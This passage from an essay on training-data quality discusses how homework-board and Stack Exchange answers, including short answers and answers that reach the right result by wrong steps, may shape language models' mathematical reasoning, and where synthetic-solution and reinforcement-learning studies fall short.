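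The reply "x = 5" is correct but shows no method. Many homework answers may be like this, since experts rated Brainly answers low for teaching value in a study by Frens and colleagues. The large gain from selecting long answers also suggests that text without steps is poor training for mathematics, although the long and short answers in that dataset probably dealt with different problems.

An answer without an explanation can still teach a method if the question asks for the method. One of the influential pages that Ruis and colleagues found is a multiple-choice question with four possible expressions for the slope of a line. The solution given is only "Correct answer: (C)", but option C is the formula for the slope.

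A wrong step can also lead to the right answer. Crossing out the two sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the same trick turns 16/65 into 1/5, which is wrong. A filter that checked only final answers would keep the first solution, and a model trained on it could learn the trick.

### From synthetic solutions to homework boards

Most of these experiments used solutions that language models had written or rewritten, which limits what we can learn from them about answers written by the public. The answers that helped most in fine-tuning were longer than 4,096 tokens, while the replies in the invented homework thread have fewer than 60 words each. Language models probably also make different mistakes from students, so a set of Claude's failed solutions wouldn't necessarily contain the algebra errors common on homework boards.

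How well reinforcement learning can correct bad reasoning also depends on the subject. A program can check whether a Countdown solution reaches its target, so training can reward the reasoning that gets there. Checking an explanation of the seasons automatically is much harder. A model that learned from forums that the seasons are caused by Earth's changing distance from the Sun might not be corrected this way, however carefully it reasoned. None of the experiments tested explanations of this kind.

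The evidence from real crowd text comes mainly from Stack Exchange, where many answers contain code that readers can run. The site's high influence on slope questions may come more from that code than from the question-and-answer format. Ruis and colleagues didn't separate the two, so their result may not hold for a board where students mostly exchange short answers.

Forums may have an advantage over synthetic solutions because a student often posts an attempt and someone else points out where it went wrong. Together they produce the checking and backtracking that Gandhi and colleagues rarely found in single documents. None of these studies tested whether a model can learn those habits from a conversation between two people. A model trained on a corpus like Dolma, which splits threads into single posts, would have little chance to do so.
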